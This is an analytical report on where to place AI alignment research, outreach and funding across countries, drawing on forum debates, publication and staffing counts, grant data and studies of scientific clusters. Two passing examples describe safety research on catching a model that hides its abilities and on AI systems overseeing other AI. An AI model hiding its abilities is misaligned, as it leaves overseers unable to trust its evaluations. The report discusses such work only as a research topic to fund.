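# How to allocate AI alignment research and outreach across countries and regions

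## The question and the reasons location could matter

AI alignment research is technical work on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, including when the systems are more capable than people. It is part of AI safety, which also covers testing, security and policy aimed at preventing serious harm from AI. Much of this wider field developed around San Francisco, Oxford and London, and the people who fund it or work in it have to decide how much of it should stay there. They can put the next researcher or million dollars near the few companies that build the most capable systems, or start work in countries and languages where hardly anyone has heard the arguments for AI safety.

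In March 2023, Shoka Kadoi raised a one-country version of this problem on LessWrong, an online forum used by alignment researchers. *How can we promote AI alignment in Japan?* (2023) appeared in English and Japanese on the day that Conjecture, a London AI safety company, and Araya, a Tokyo AI company, opened a two-day workshop in Tokyo for 30 to 40 people. The workshop's premise was that safety research in Japan and in the West had mostly developed separately.

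One commenter asked why Japan mattered, since progress towards very powerful AI seemed to be coming out of the US, and whether many people in Japan might build such AI but had not engaged with the alignment literature. Another had wondered how much languages such as Japanese, Russian or Chinese were likely to matter. Crossing each cultural gap takes a lot of effort and resources are limited, so it would help to know this before sending anyone. The first argument in reply was that if Japanese academics turned out to be less "allergic" to alignment than Western ones, the ideas could travel back to the US, where people would listen more openly to something strange if it came from another culture. The second was that Kadoi seemed to be in Japan already and to have more opportunity there than anywhere else.

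The commenter offered no evidence for the claim about foreign ideas, and nobody in the thread tried to rank the languages. The same question soon came up about India, when a reader of *Japan AI Alignment Conference Postmortem*, an account of the Tokyo workshop, asked whether anyone was planning alignment education or recruitment there.

### Kinds of work

A frontier developer is a company or institute that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Examples include OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco and Google DeepMind in London. An analysis from the California State Assembly describes frontier models as the largest and most powerful AI systems, and *California SB 53* (2025) uses "frontier developer" as a legal term.

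Direct work means doing alignment research or safety testing, such as designing a test that catches a model hiding its abilities. Outreach means explaining alignment to researchers, officials or members of the public who are unfamiliar with it, often in another language. Translation alone may not achieve much. In *The best AI safety introductions for Japanese speakers*, members of a Tokyo group pointed out that any web browser can already translate the English material, and that Japanese readers instead lacked a reason why British and American views of AI should matter in Japan.

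Field-building covers the courses, fellowships, offices and events that bring people into AI safety and keep them there. The usual argument for it is that an hour of field-building may lead to many hours of direct work by other people. *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, illustrates this with BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety. BlueDot employs seven people. Its work has reached over 7,000 others, and almost 1,000 of them now work full-time in AI safety. By the guide's reasoning, if the courses made each of those people about 10% more likely to join, BlueDot deserves credit for nearly 100 careers, or about 14 per member of staff.

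But the 10% is an assumption. At 1%, the same calculation gives ten careers, or between one and two per member of staff, and the staff might have done about as well by going into research themselves. The argument therefore depends on counterfactual impact, the difference an action makes compared with what would have happened without it. Asya, who makes the argument, works at Coefficient Giving, a very large funder of AI safety. Asya's *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* discloses that Coefficient Giving funds both BlueDot and 80,000 Hours.

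Outreach can also do damage. One participant in the 2023 thread told Kadoi that people in the US and UK still disagreed about whether to tell everyone about alignment, because some feared that publicity would draw more people into a race to build powerful AI first. A clumsy first explanation is another danger, because lock-in, the persistence of a first message or translation, makes early mistakes hard to correct. A funder entering a new language therefore has to consider who explains alignment first as well as how soon.

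### Five routes from a place to lower risk

Work in a country could reduce risk in at least five ways: influencing developers there, influencing its government, finding talented people, producing research that people can use anywhere, or developing ideas that later reach the main developers' countries. A country can be excellent for one of these and useless for another, so a question like "Does Japan matter?" has no single answer.

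The sceptical commenter had in mind influence on developers. For example, an alignment researcher in Berkeley could show a friend at Anthropic a better safety test over lunch, and the company might adopt it. *Say nay to the Bay as the default*, an older forum debate, concerns where effective altruists should gather in the US. Effective altruism is a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good, and it supplied many of AI safety's early staff and donors. One commenter there called the case for keeping the main centre in the San Francisco Bay Area "totally ironclad" for anyone who ranks AI as the biggest risk. Another pointed out that DeepMind is mostly in London and that Google and Meta spread their AI research over many sites.

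This route is unavailable where nobody trains frontier models, but those places can change. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) estimates that open-weight models, which anyone can download, trail the frontier by 3 to 12 months. Its contributors include staff of Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei, as well as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

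A government can act on AI without a frontier developer on its territory. Japan chaired the G7 in 2023 and led the talks behind the Hiroshima AI Process, a policy framework that the G7 leaders endorsed, according to JETRO's *Japan's Appeal as an Investment Target for AI Companies*. JETRO, Japan's trade and investment agency, wrote the page to attract companies. Japan set up an AI Safety Institute in 2024, which Takahashi (2024) counts as the world's third in a talk on Japan's safety organisations. Someone who had explained alignment to the right officials in Tokyo before the 2023 summit might have reached seven governments through them.

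It is less clear how much that would have been worth. California can impose duties on the companies in San Francisco, while Tokyo mostly has to persuade them. So working through government looks most effective where the developers are, with diplomacy as a weaker substitute elsewhere. Open-weight models narrow this gap somewhat, because they give every government something to prepare for. Casper and Mindermann note that the risks from these models spread across borders and that nobody can reverse a release.

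Talented people can start out far from any AI developer and then move. Asya tells the story of Ryan Kidd, who helped run the effective altruism group at the University of Queensland in Australia while doing a physics doctorate. Kidd took an introductory course on AI safety, applied unsuccessfully to two research institutes, and joined the pilot of MATS, a fellowship that pairs newcomers with experienced researchers. He then sent one of its organisers a document on how to improve the programme, and he has co-led MATS since late 2022. He didn't need a frontier developer in Brisbane to do this, but he did need money, a visa and good English to leave. It is hard to say how much credit the Queensland group deserves, because Kidd had already read LessWrong at school.

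Where research is done hardly matters to readers if anyone can use it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) drew on over 100 experts and an advisory panel with nominees from 29 nations, and the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources now offers it to Australian policymakers (*International AI safety report 2026*, 2025). The report surveys evidence and contains no new alignment technique, but a published technique can also be used in other countries. Casper and Mindermann argue that competitors often lose little by sharing safety research, at least when it doesn't involve sensitive intellectual property.

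Some research can't be done everywhere. Casper and Mindermann report that frontier developers increasingly use AI systems to oversee other AI systems internally, and a researcher in Osaka without access can hardly study an arrangement that exists only inside a company in San Francisco. If results are equally useful wherever they come from, their portability gives no reason to prefer any particular country, so a funder should look for the best researchers per dollar. That may favour cheap cities or whichever city makes researchers most productive.

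The remaining route is reimport, in which an idea neglected at home can take hold abroad and then return to a better reception. For example, an American professor might dismiss alignment when a blogger in Berkeley brings it up, but read about it with interest five years later in a paper from the University of Tokyo. For this to happen, Japanese academics have to be more receptive than American ones, they have to produce something that Americans read, and the Americans have to give it a fairer hearing because it is foreign. If each of these three steps had an even chance, independently of the others, all three would happen one time in eight. Researchers can test the last step most easily, at least with ideas from outside AI.

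### Where to live, where to open, where to spend

The two arguments in the reply to Kadoi suit different audiences. "You are already in Japan" is a good reason for Kadoi to work there, but a much weaker reason for a foundation in San Francisco to fund work there, since it only shows that one willing person is available. The reimport argument, if true, would be a reason for the foundation to pay for work in Japan even if it had to find the people first.

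A person deciding where to live has to weigh rent, visas, family, language and career stage. A hub is a city with enough AI safety organisations and shared offices for people to meet and find jobs. Newcomers probably gain more from chance meetings there than people who already have many contacts in the field. But native Japanese speakers are common in Tokyo and very rare in AI safety, and one who moved to Berkeley would lose most of the value of their Japanese for outreach.

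An organisation deciding where to open must consider what others will do. *Say nay to the Bay as the default* argues that the existing hubs arose largely by accident. Oxford, for example, was where the philosophers who founded effective altruism happened to live. The paper suggests that people starting new programmes consider the American East Coast, but accepts that AI safety groups may be best placed in the Bay Area. One commenter objected that "the hub should be on the East Coast" and "new projects should start on the East Coast" are separate claims. In the commenter's view, everyone might be better off somewhere cheap and central like Barcelona if they all moved together, but a group that moved alone would no longer be near other groups and its funders. The commenter guessed that a coordinated move would take each major organisation weeks or months of work.

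A funder has more freedom than either, because it can pay for work in several countries at once without moving any staff. Asya's team at Coefficient Giving gave away over $150 million in 2025. Funders should allocate that kind of money by marginal value, the good that the next unit of money or work does, rather than by the average so far. A hub can have the best average record and still be a poor place for the next dollar if its good projects already have what they need. A country with no record might have an excellent first project to fund, or nobody able to run one. *Case for funding AI safety in Japan* claims that the Japanese groups, several of them founded since 2023, have plenty of interest and demand but too little money. That is a claim about marginal value, and it comes from someone seeking funds, so a funder would want to check it.

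These decisions can differ without contradicting each other. It may make sense for an engineer from Tokyo to move to San Francisco, for a course in Tokyo to stay there, and for a funder to pay for both.

### What kinds of evidence exist

No controlled trial compares countries. A trial could randomly choose fifteen of thirty countries that the field has barely reached, fund a course and an office in each of the fifteen, and after five years count the alignment researchers from all thirty. That count would still miss much of what matters, because one exceptional researcher may contribute as much as a hundred ordinary ones and nobody can directly observe a catastrophe that did not happen.

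The field lacks this sort of comparison even for single programmes. For *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Chris Clay reviewed more than 600 profiles of people from nine fellowships and preliminarily found that around 80% of alumni were still working in AI safety. Some of them would have been working in the field without a fellowship. Clay publicly asked for help estimating how many, but *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* reports that nobody appears to have done so.

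Surveys have a similar weakness. When Asya's team asked 329 people in 2023 what had most influenced their careers, 60% listed, without prompting, a programme or organisation that the team was funding among their top four influences. This suggests that deliberate efforts can change what people work on. But the respondents were already doing relevant work or likely to do it, so the survey left out people who encountered the same programmes and weren't influenced by them. The team was also assessing its own grants, and Asya acknowledges having no rigorous method for comparing this kind of work with direct work.

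The case for or against a country therefore has to rest on a mix of weaker evidence. Headcounts and budgets show where people and money are, but not what adding more would achieve. Economists have studied historical events and transport changes that happened to affect how easily scientists could meet or read each other's work. Psychologists have run experiments on how people judge foreign ideas, and historians can supply cases of ideas that went abroad and came back. Organisers in Japan, China, Brazil, Africa and India have described their own attempts, often while seeking funding for the next one. A study of distance between scientists may help a funder judge influence on developers but not on governments. An organiser's account of a year in Tokyo may be the only evidence of whether officials listened.

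## Counts of developers, safety researchers and money by country

Most of the companies that build the most capable AI systems are American, and nearly all the rest are Chinese. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines models' results on many benchmarks into one index. In its May 2026 table, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro 157, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 156 and Meta's Muse Spark 155. Among Chinese models, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 152, and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Max and Z.ai's GLM-5.1 each scored 150.

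The table also lists developers in France (Mistral AI) and the United Arab Emirates (the Technology Innovation Institute). Mistral's Mixtral 8x22B scored 121 and the institute's Falcon-40B scored 104. Those models came out in 2024 and 2023, respectively, so their scores are weak evidence of what either country could train now.

The table uses each organisation's country, and Epoch AI lists Google DeepMind as American, presumably because Google owns it. A funder who wants alignment researchers to meet DeepMind's London staff in person should therefore count the UK as well.

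### How far behind the Chinese models are

Epoch AI found that open-weight models lagged the world's leading model by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day, it took the best open model then available and identified the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The average rises to six months if the open model must have the higher score, not just one within the margin of error. For example, Kimi K2.6 came out in April 2026 with a score between those of OpenAI's GPT-5.1, from November 2025, and GPT-5.2, from December.

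Most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so how far open-weight models lag is a fair guide to how far China is behind. The overlap isn't complete, since OpenAI has released an open model and Alibaba keeps some of its models closed.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, got a similar result for hacking. Its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber*, published in July 2026, tested models on 70 short tasks with five attempts at each. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI had measured lags of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. It cautions against inferring anything about other capabilities from these tests.

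Some other estimates of the lag are longer. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged GLM-5.2 similar overall to GPT-5.2, which implies a lag of about 6 months. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gave a lag of 6 to 7 months on cyber tasks for the newer GLM-5.3.

Epoch AI has two reasons to suspect that its four-month estimate of the gap between open and closed models is too low. Open models tend to do worse on benchmarks with private questions, and the leading closed developers don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong analysis, compares public with private benchmarks and suggests that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would make it nearly eight months. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, adds that both CAISI and Epoch AI test models in simple standard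 setups, without the coding tools that developers train them to use. It's unclear which side this favours.

Even an eight-month lag is short compared with the time it takes to train a researcher. If the lag holds, a two-year alignment programme started in Beijing today will produce graduates who work on Chinese models more capable than any American model now on sale.

### Safety articles

Safety researchers are harder to count than developers. The broadest count comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The count covers English-language articles on AI safety from 2019 to 2024.

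| Country | Safety articles | Share of all safety articles | Growth, 2019–2024 | Share of highly cited safety articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 21% | 66% | 30% |
| China | 6,772 | 12% | 365% | 16% |
| Germany | 2,588 | 5% | 139% | 5% |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 4% | 119% | 6% |
| India | 2,327 | 4% | 1,481% | 2% |
| Japan | 931 | 2% | 130% | outside the top ten |

The highly cited articles are the 10% with the most citations in each year. About 14% of both American and Chinese articles are in this group, so China's output looks no less influential per article than America's on this measure. India's share is 4%. Australia has the highest share among the larger producers, at 19% (230 of 1,186 articles). South Korea is tenth in the highly cited table, with 99 articles. Japan is not in that table, so at most about one in ten of its articles can be highly cited.

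An article counts for a country if at least one author works at an organisation there. An article by one author in Texas and one in Tokyo counts once for the US and once for Japan. Nationality doesn't affect the count, so a Japanese researcher who moves to Berkeley adds to the US total from then on. A country that supplies the field with many talented people could have a low count because they leave.

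### What ETO counts as safety

ETO's staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and labeled each as AI safety or not. Other researchers independently labeled 256 of the same articles, and their labels matched the staff's 75% of the time. The staff then wrote 83 rough rules, most of them searches for keywords and similar patterns, and used them to train a statistical model to sort all the English-language AI articles in the database.

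ETO's *Documentation* reports that human readers had labelled as safety 73% of the articles that the model marked as safety, and that the model found 80% of the articles that humans had labelled as safety. Roughly a quarter of the articles in the count therefore don't belong there, even by ETO's own definition.

ETO's *How we define AI safety* uses a broad definition that includes any research focused on making AI systems do their intended job with few harmful side effects in real conditions. This covers alignment, explainability, bias and robustness (how well a system copes with unusual or hostile inputs), but leaves out research agendas and most work on public policy. A paper on why a hospital's scan-reading AI fails with a new machine would probably count, as would one on catching a model that hides its abilities, and the country totals don't separate the two.

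India's growth of 1,481% is hard to interpret for this reason. India published almost sixteen times as many safety articles in 2024 as in 2019, but most of them could be about explaining medical or farming models, with hardly any about alignment. Someone would have to read a sample to find out.

*How much of ML research is about AI safety*, also on LessWrong, used a language model to classify every paper accepted at three leading machine-learning conferences from 2019 to 2026. It found 2,328 safety papers, or 4.2% of the total, a share that rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026. ETO's percentages imply about 56,000 safety articles worldwide, or 24 times as many.

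ETO only includes articles with an English title or abstract, so China's 12% is a share of those articles only. Chinese policies make it hard for ETO to get Chinese-language publications, and ETO asks readers to treat its figures for China with special care. Monthly counts of Chinese safety papers give a more detailed picture. The database also omits research that companies don't publish, which probably includes some of the most relevant work on frontier models. A Japanese textbook or a seminar for officials in Brasília would not be counted either, although a funder of outreach would be paying for exactly this kind of work.

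Changes over time also need careful interpretation. The US share of safety articles was 40% in ETO's *The state of global AI safety research*, which covered 2017 to 2022, and 30% in ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, which covered 2018 to 2023. It is now 21%. China's share was 12% each time.

Some of the fall in the number of American articles between ETO's second and latest editions must come from changes in its data or methods, so the fall does not by itself show that America is losing its lead. The second edition has about 13,500 American articles (30% of roughly 45,000), while the latest has 11,829. The count should have risen, because the newer period drops 2018 and adds 2024, and American output was growing.

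### People at safety organisations

McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) counts people instead of articles. It estimates that about 600 full-time equivalents did technical AI safety work in 2025, up from 300 in 2022, and about 500 did non-technical work, such as policy and advocacy, up from 100. A full-time equivalent is one full-time job or several part-time jobs that add up to one.

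McAleese used Google Search and Gemini Deep Research, an AI research tool, to find organisations, then visited their websites and estimated how many people at each worked on safety. The largest technical entries are AISI with 50 people, Anthropic with 40 and METR, an American organisation that tests models, with 31.

The list has no country column. A reader can sort it by headquarters, but international organisations and remote staff make this unreliable. For example, Google DeepMind's 30 people could count towards the UK or the US, depending on whether one goes by office location or parent company.

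Some gaps are clear even without sorting every entry by country. The only Chinese group on the technical list is Yaodong Yang's at Peking University, whose 10 people make up under 2% of the list's total. By comparison, China accounts for 12% of ETO's articles. The non-technical list has a few more Chinese organisations, such as Concordia AI, which has 8 people. Neither list appears to include any organisation based in Japan, India, Brazil or Africa.

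This can't be right for Japan, at least, because several AI safety groups already existed there. An English-language search is likely to find organisations that describe themselves in English as working on AI safety. Using the list to decide which countries the field has neglected would be partly circular, since countries whose organisations are hard to find in English would appear the most neglected.

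A commenter from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research centre in Berkeley, made a similar objection. He said that the post left out many Chinese groups, including some that openly call themselves AI safety groups, and that it measured how many people work at AI safety organisations. Plenty of academics work on safety without belonging to one. He also put his own centre at about 18 technical full-time equivalents, whereas McAleese counted 10. If the count can be that far off for a well-known group in Berkeley, a count of zero for a whole country is very weak evidence that nobody there works on safety.

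Other errors make the counts too high. A researcher at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence thought perhaps a quarter of the 25 people listed for the centre worked on the risks from very powerful AI. McAleese accepted that some of the figures might be too high. The totals are probably accurate enough to show that the field has hundreds or a few thousand people rather than tens of thousands, but they can't be used to rank countries.

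### Grants

The Alignment Project is a useful test of where money goes when a funder accepts proposals from abroad. AISI leads the fund, which started in 2025 and gives researchers in many disciplines up to £1 million each. Its backers include governments, companies and charities, and OpenAI contributed £5.6 million of the £27 million total.

AISI received more than 800 applications to the first round, from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60, with an average of about £450,000 per project. The funded projects come from eight countries, according to the UK government's February 2026 statement *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

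Of the 42 countries that applied, 34 got nothing, or slightly fewer if some of the winners have partners elsewhere. This could easily happen without favouritism, because only about 7.5% of applications succeeded. A country that sent one application with an average chance of success had a 92.5% chance of getting nothing, and a country that sent five such applications still had about a 68% chance. Most of the countries probably sent only a few. Detecting a bias would require the number and quality of applications from each country, which these totals don't include.

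They also don't give the amount each country received. The headline figure of eight countries would be the same even if one country had won 50 of the 60 grants.

The Alignment Project's £27 million is also well under a third of the more than $150 million that one team at Coefficient Giving, the largest private funder, gave away in 2025. A funder who wants to know where most of the money goes would need country totals from Coefficient Giving and from the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes smaller grants, often to individuals. Those totals should count grants by where the work happens. Counting by the grantee's postal address would make a grant to BlueDot Impact in London British, even if it paid for a course that someone took online in Nairobi.

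### Why a low count is not enough

The best evidence in these data that some countries neglect safety research comes from comparing each country's safety articles with all its AI articles. ETO counts both in the same way, so the comparison accounts for the size of each country's AI research.

| Country | All AI articles, 2019–2024 | Safety articles per 1,000 AI articles |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 261,681 | 45 |
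| Germany | 66,723 | 39 |
| United Kingdom | 77,219 | 32 |
| Japan | 57,389 | 16 |
| China | 459,932 | 15 |
| India | 186,797 | 12 |

China has 25% of all AI articles and 12% of those on safety. The US has 14% and 21%, and India has 10% and 4%. If Japanese AI researchers wrote about safety as often as American ones do, Japan would have about 2,600 safety articles instead of 931.

This suggests that Japan, China and India have many AI researchers who could work on safety and don't. It doesn't follow that the next million dollars would do more good there, because countries differ in more than the number of people already working on safety. If that were the only difference, the money would do more good there, since the best projects usually get done first.

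Suppose the value of safety work in a country is *a* × ln(*n*), where *n* is the number of researchers and *a* measures how well the country suits the work. The next researcher then adds about *a*/*n*. If *a* is the same in a country with 10 researchers and a country with 100, the next researcher adds ten times as much in the country with 10. If *a* is ten times lower in the country with 10, because there are no supervisors and few people want the jobs, the next researcher adds the same amount in both. If researchers and funders have already gone where conditions are good, *n* will tend to be low where *a* is low, and funders can't tell from the count alone where to spend.

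The formula could also be wrong where there are few researchers. A lone alignment researcher in Osaka has nobody to check their work or take over if they leave, so the fifth person there may well add more than the first.

Which count matters also depends on how work in a country would reduce risk. For techniques that people can use anywhere, the value of one more depends on the world total. For explaining alignment to Japanese officials, the right count is close to the number of people who can already do so in Japanese, for which ETO has no figures.

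The gap may also be closing without new funding. Between 2019 and 2024, the number of AI safety articles from Japan rose by 130%, while its total number of AI articles rose by 14%. In India, safety articles rose by 1,481% and all AI articles by 212%. A funder who starts now could take credit for growth that would have happened anyway. But if few of these articles are about alignment, alignment research could be as neglected as before.

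A list of good projects, showing which went ahead and which failed for lack of money, would be better evidence. The Japanese organisers seeking funds claim to have such projects. The Alignment Project has something similar in the 41 proposals, from many countries, that it shortlisted but didn't fund. Some must have been weak, but others may have missed out only because the money ran out. If AISI published how many it would have funded with another £10 million, and where the applicants worked, a funder would learn more about marginal value than from all of ETO's article counts.

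## Studies of distance and the case for working near frontier developers

Counts of articles and grants can't show whether the same researcher would achieve more in Berkeley than in Osaka, though many people in AI safety act as if she would. *There Should Be More AI Safety Hubs*, a forum post that argues for spreading out, starts by noting that most of the field's talent is in San Francisco, Berkeley, London, Oxford and Washington. Economists have long studied the same question for scientists and inventors, and their findings support a narrower case for proximity than people usually make.

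### What nearness to a developer can give

The most obvious benefit is a job inside the company. Someone on the staff of Anthropic or OpenAI can test a model before its release and argue for changes in how the company trains the next one. According to the same post, many AI safety jobs require applicants to move to a hub or strongly favour those who do. Hiring is probably faster there too. Someone who lives in San Francisco and has a work permit can interview at short notice, and some of the interviewers may already know her, while a candidate in Osaka may need months to get a visa.

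Access to unreleased models is harder to get from outside. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Its first proposal was that AI companies host embedded evaluators, people from outside organisations who examine a company's systems from within. Anthropic committed to this unilaterally, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. An embedded evaluator could examine a model weeks before the public knows it exists, or ask an engineer why the company dropped a test, and this work favours people who can be on site.

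But an organization can get access without being nearby. AISI, which has its headquarters in London, has tested American companies' models before release. It had a government's backing, which an independent researcher in São Paulo doesn't, and it still announced in 2024 that it would open an office in San Francisco.

Working near developers also lets researchers hear things informally. Companies publish what worked far more often than what failed, so a researcher who hears over dinner that a developer tried her idea last year and gave up may save six months. People in hubs mention this benefit more than any other, though it is the hardest for them to document. One way to look for it is through patents, which record who used whose ideas.

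### Patents and clusters

Jaffe, Trajtenberg and Henderson (1993), in *Geographic Localization of Knowledge Spillovers as Evidenced by Patent Citations*, compared the locations of patents with those of the earlier patents they cited. Related research is often concentrated in one place, as chip design is in California, so some citations would be local even if distance had no effect. To account for this, they estimated a control frequency, which is how often the two patents would come from the same place merely because of that concentration. Patents came from the same country, state and metropolitan area as the patents they cited more often than this concentration would explain. The effect was especially clear for metropolitan areas, and it faded with time.

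The fading matters for alignment because, if nearby inventors mainly learn of an idea sooner, distance delays a researcher's access to it by some months rather than preventing it. The paper also appeared before most of its readers had the web, and alignment researchers now post results online for anyone to read the same day. However, the test depends on how well the control frequency reflects where inventors do related work. If a city specialises in something narrower than the comparison can detect, its inventors will cite each other because they work on the same problem, whether or not they meet. *Localized Knowledge Spillovers* reran this type of test with boundaries that follow clusters of research laboratories instead of city limits, and also linked the clustering to local citations.

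Citations show that ideas travel more easily over short distances, but not that proximity makes people more productive. The standard reference on productivity has been Moretti (2021), *The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Inventors*. The ten largest clusters hold 69% of American inventors in computer science, 77% in semiconductors and 59% in biology. Moretti followed 109,846 inventors over time and reported that those who moved to a city with a large cluster in their own field then produced considerably more patents, and better ones. If this carried over to alignment, it would be a strong argument for paying people to move to the Bay Area.

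The causal part of that result did not hold up when the economist Michael Wiebe checked the code. The American Economic Review, which published Moretti's paper, has since published Wiebe's comment on it. Bigger clusters do have more patents per inventor. But ambitious inventors may choose big clusters, or a local subsidy may both attract inventors and pay for patents, so Moretti used two further tests to rule out these explanations.

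In the first test, Moretti tracked inventors before and after a move. Wiebe's *Moretti replication published in AER* explains that the model behind this test didn't use the change in cluster size that comes from moving. When Wiebe used that change, he found no effect. The second test predicted a cluster's size from the number of inventors its firms employed in the same field in other cities, on the assumption that this number is unrelated to local subsidies. The code computed the prediction wrongly because it didn't sort the data by city. The corrected version also gave a null result.

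Wiebe concludes that the correlation may not be causal, but he does not show that clusters have no effect. Some of his other corrections favour big clusters. The link between cluster size and patenting is much stronger in the largest clusters than Moretti reported, so if it is causal, San Francisco gains more from it than Moretti's results implied. With another correction, however, patent quality, as measured by citations, falls as clusters grow. Wiebe suggests that large firms in large cities may file many patents just to use in lawsuits.

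Coefficient Giving hired Wiebe to extend Moretti's paper because the paper was the main evidence on technology clusters behind its grants for housing policy. An AI safety funder that wants its grantees in Berkeley because clusters make inventors productive is relying on the same evidence and should now put less weight on it.

Two other papers look at individual star inventors instead of the size of the cluster. *Marshall meets Bartik* (Murata and Nakajima, 2026) reports that the arrival of top inventors has a causal effect on patenting by the inventors already in a place. To isolate this effect, it uses differences in state taxes, which can lead top inventors to move for reasons unrelated to how local research is going. *Benefiting Colleagues but not the City* (Zacchia, 2018) looks at a star's close collaborators and at other inventors in the same urban area after the star relocates, counting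 only patents that the collaborators made without the star. As the title indicates, only the collaborators gained.

These two results are hard to reconcile fully. But if Zacchia is right, living a mile from Anthropic doesn't help a researcher who doesn't work with anyone there.

### Laboratories that had to move

The cleanest evidence on how meeting people affects collaboration comes from the removal of asbestos from the Jussieu campus in Paris. France banned asbestos from public buildings in 1996, and the campus began clearing its towers in 1997. Laboratories moved in five waves over 17 years, often at short notice and with little say in where they went. *Microgeography and the Direction of Inventive Activity* (Catalini, 2018) therefore treats the moves as close to a natural experiment. Before the removals, pairs of laboratories in the same building were 2.75 times as likely to collaborate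 as other pairs, but laboratories normally choose neighbours they already want to work with, so no one could tell how much of the difference was due to sharing a building.

During the removals, 383 pairs of laboratories came to share a building and 248 pairs stopped sharing one. Catalini compared each pair with itself before and after the change. Sharing a building made a pair 3.5 times as likely to publish together, raising the share of pairs that collaborated in a given year from 0.4% to roughly 1.4%. Most of the increase came from pairs that worked on dissimilar topics and would otherwise have had trouble finding each other.

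Separation had no significant effect on whether a pair collaborated. Laboratories that had got to know each other kept working together after one of them moved out. Catalini explains that being nearby lowers both search costs and execution costs. Search costs are what it takes to find a collaborator, and they arise only once. Execution costs are what it takes to carry out joint work, such as meeting and explaining complicated things, and they rise again as soon as the laboratories separate. If execution costs decided who works together, separation should have undone the effect of sharing a building. It didn't, so search costs probably matter more in deciding who works together.

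The ease of working together seems to affect quality instead. Pairs that came to share a building were 1.36 times as likely to produce a paper in the top quarter by citations. They also seem to have published more weak papers, presumably because a mediocre idea is worth trying when the collaborator is nearby.

Catalini compared towers on a single campus, where the average pair of laboratories was 170 metres apart and the most distant pair less than half a kilometre. He found that scientists even this close together often fail to meet. Moving to San Francisco to be near OpenAI may therefore achieve very little for someone who doesn't share an office with anybody relevant. A short meeting, however, may achieve a lot. Catalini cites an experiment in which Boudreau and colleagues randomly put scientists from one university in a room together for 90 minutes, which made them 75% more likely to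 apply jointly for a grant. A researcher from Osaka could have many meetings of that length during a fortnight in Berkeley.

### Remote teams

*Remote Collaboration Fuses Fewer Breakthrough Ideas* (Lin, Frey and Wu, 2022) compared teams in a single city with teams spread across two or more, using about 20 million research papers from 1960 to 2020 and 4 million patents from 1976 to 2020.

They scored each paper for disruption, on a scale from −1 to 1. The score rises when later work cites the paper but not the earlier work it built on, and falls when later work cites both. Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on DNA scores 0.96, because hardly anyone who cited it also cited the earlier work. The 2001 human genome paper was a huge achievement, but it scores −0.017 because it developed an existing line of research.

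Lin and colleagues found that the share of papers with a positive score fell from 28% to 22% as the distance between authors rose from zero to more than 600 kilometres. But remote teams also tend to be larger, and are more common in some fields and in recent decades. After adjusting for these differences, for who the authors were, and for other factors, the fall was from 20.4% to 19.5%. For patents, the raw fall was from 67% to 55%, and the adjusted fall was from 58.2% to 56.5%. Most of the raw gap therefore comes from the kinds of teams that work remotely. The remaining gap is statistically detectable with this much data, but a relative fall of 3% or 4% is small next to the differences between individual researchers. On average, papers by more distant teams also got more citations in their first five years.

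Nearly 90,000 papers in *Nature*, *Science* and two other journals stated what each author contributed. When the same scientist switched from a local team to a remote one, the chance that they helped conceive the research fell from 63% to 51%, while the chance that they performed experiments barely changed. A gap in seniority also made remote teammates less likely to develop ideas together. Two remote authors with equal citations had a 33% chance of conceiving the work together, but only a 23% chance if one had ten thousand times as many citations as the other. In local teams, the citation gap made almost no difference.

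For alignment, this suggests that a famous researcher in Berkeley who takes on an unknown collaborator in Nairobi may send her experiments to run but seldom ask her which are worth running. She would then get plenty of practice at coding but little at choosing problems, the skill she would most need to found a new group in Nairobi.

### Scientists who lost their colleagues

If working beside excellent people makes scientists more productive, losing those people should make them less so. In 1933 the Nazi government passed a law that expelled Jewish and politically unwelcome people from public posts, including at universities. In *大学学部内での研究者間ピア効果*, a Japanese review of the main study of these dismissals, Onozuka (小野塚, 2012) reports that between 13% and 18% of the researchers at German universities lost their jobs in 1933 and 1934. Those dismissed had better records than average. Some departments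 lost more than half of their scholars while others at the same university lost nobody.

Waldinger (2012), in *Peer effects in science*, used this variation to study the physicists, chemists and mathematicians who stayed. He collected data on all scientists in those fields at German universities from 1925 to 1938 and compared the output of those in departments that had lost many colleagues with the output of those in departments that had lost few. He found no evidence that local colleagues affected a scientist's productivity, even when the lost colleagues were very good.

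This result is strange for anyone who believes in hubs, and it needs to be treated with care because Germany in the 1930s was not a normal place to do science. Scientists who stayed may have inherited money, laboratory space or students from colleagues the government expelled, which could hide the harm of losing those colleagues. But two findings in a working-paper version of *Peer Effects in Science* make the result more believable. First, co-authors did matter to professors, since losing one of average quality cut a scientist's output by about 13% in physics and 16.5% in chemistry. Second, the quality of the local department, which made no difference to professors, was very important for doctoral students. The paper's explanation is that young researchers don't yet have a network outside their own university.

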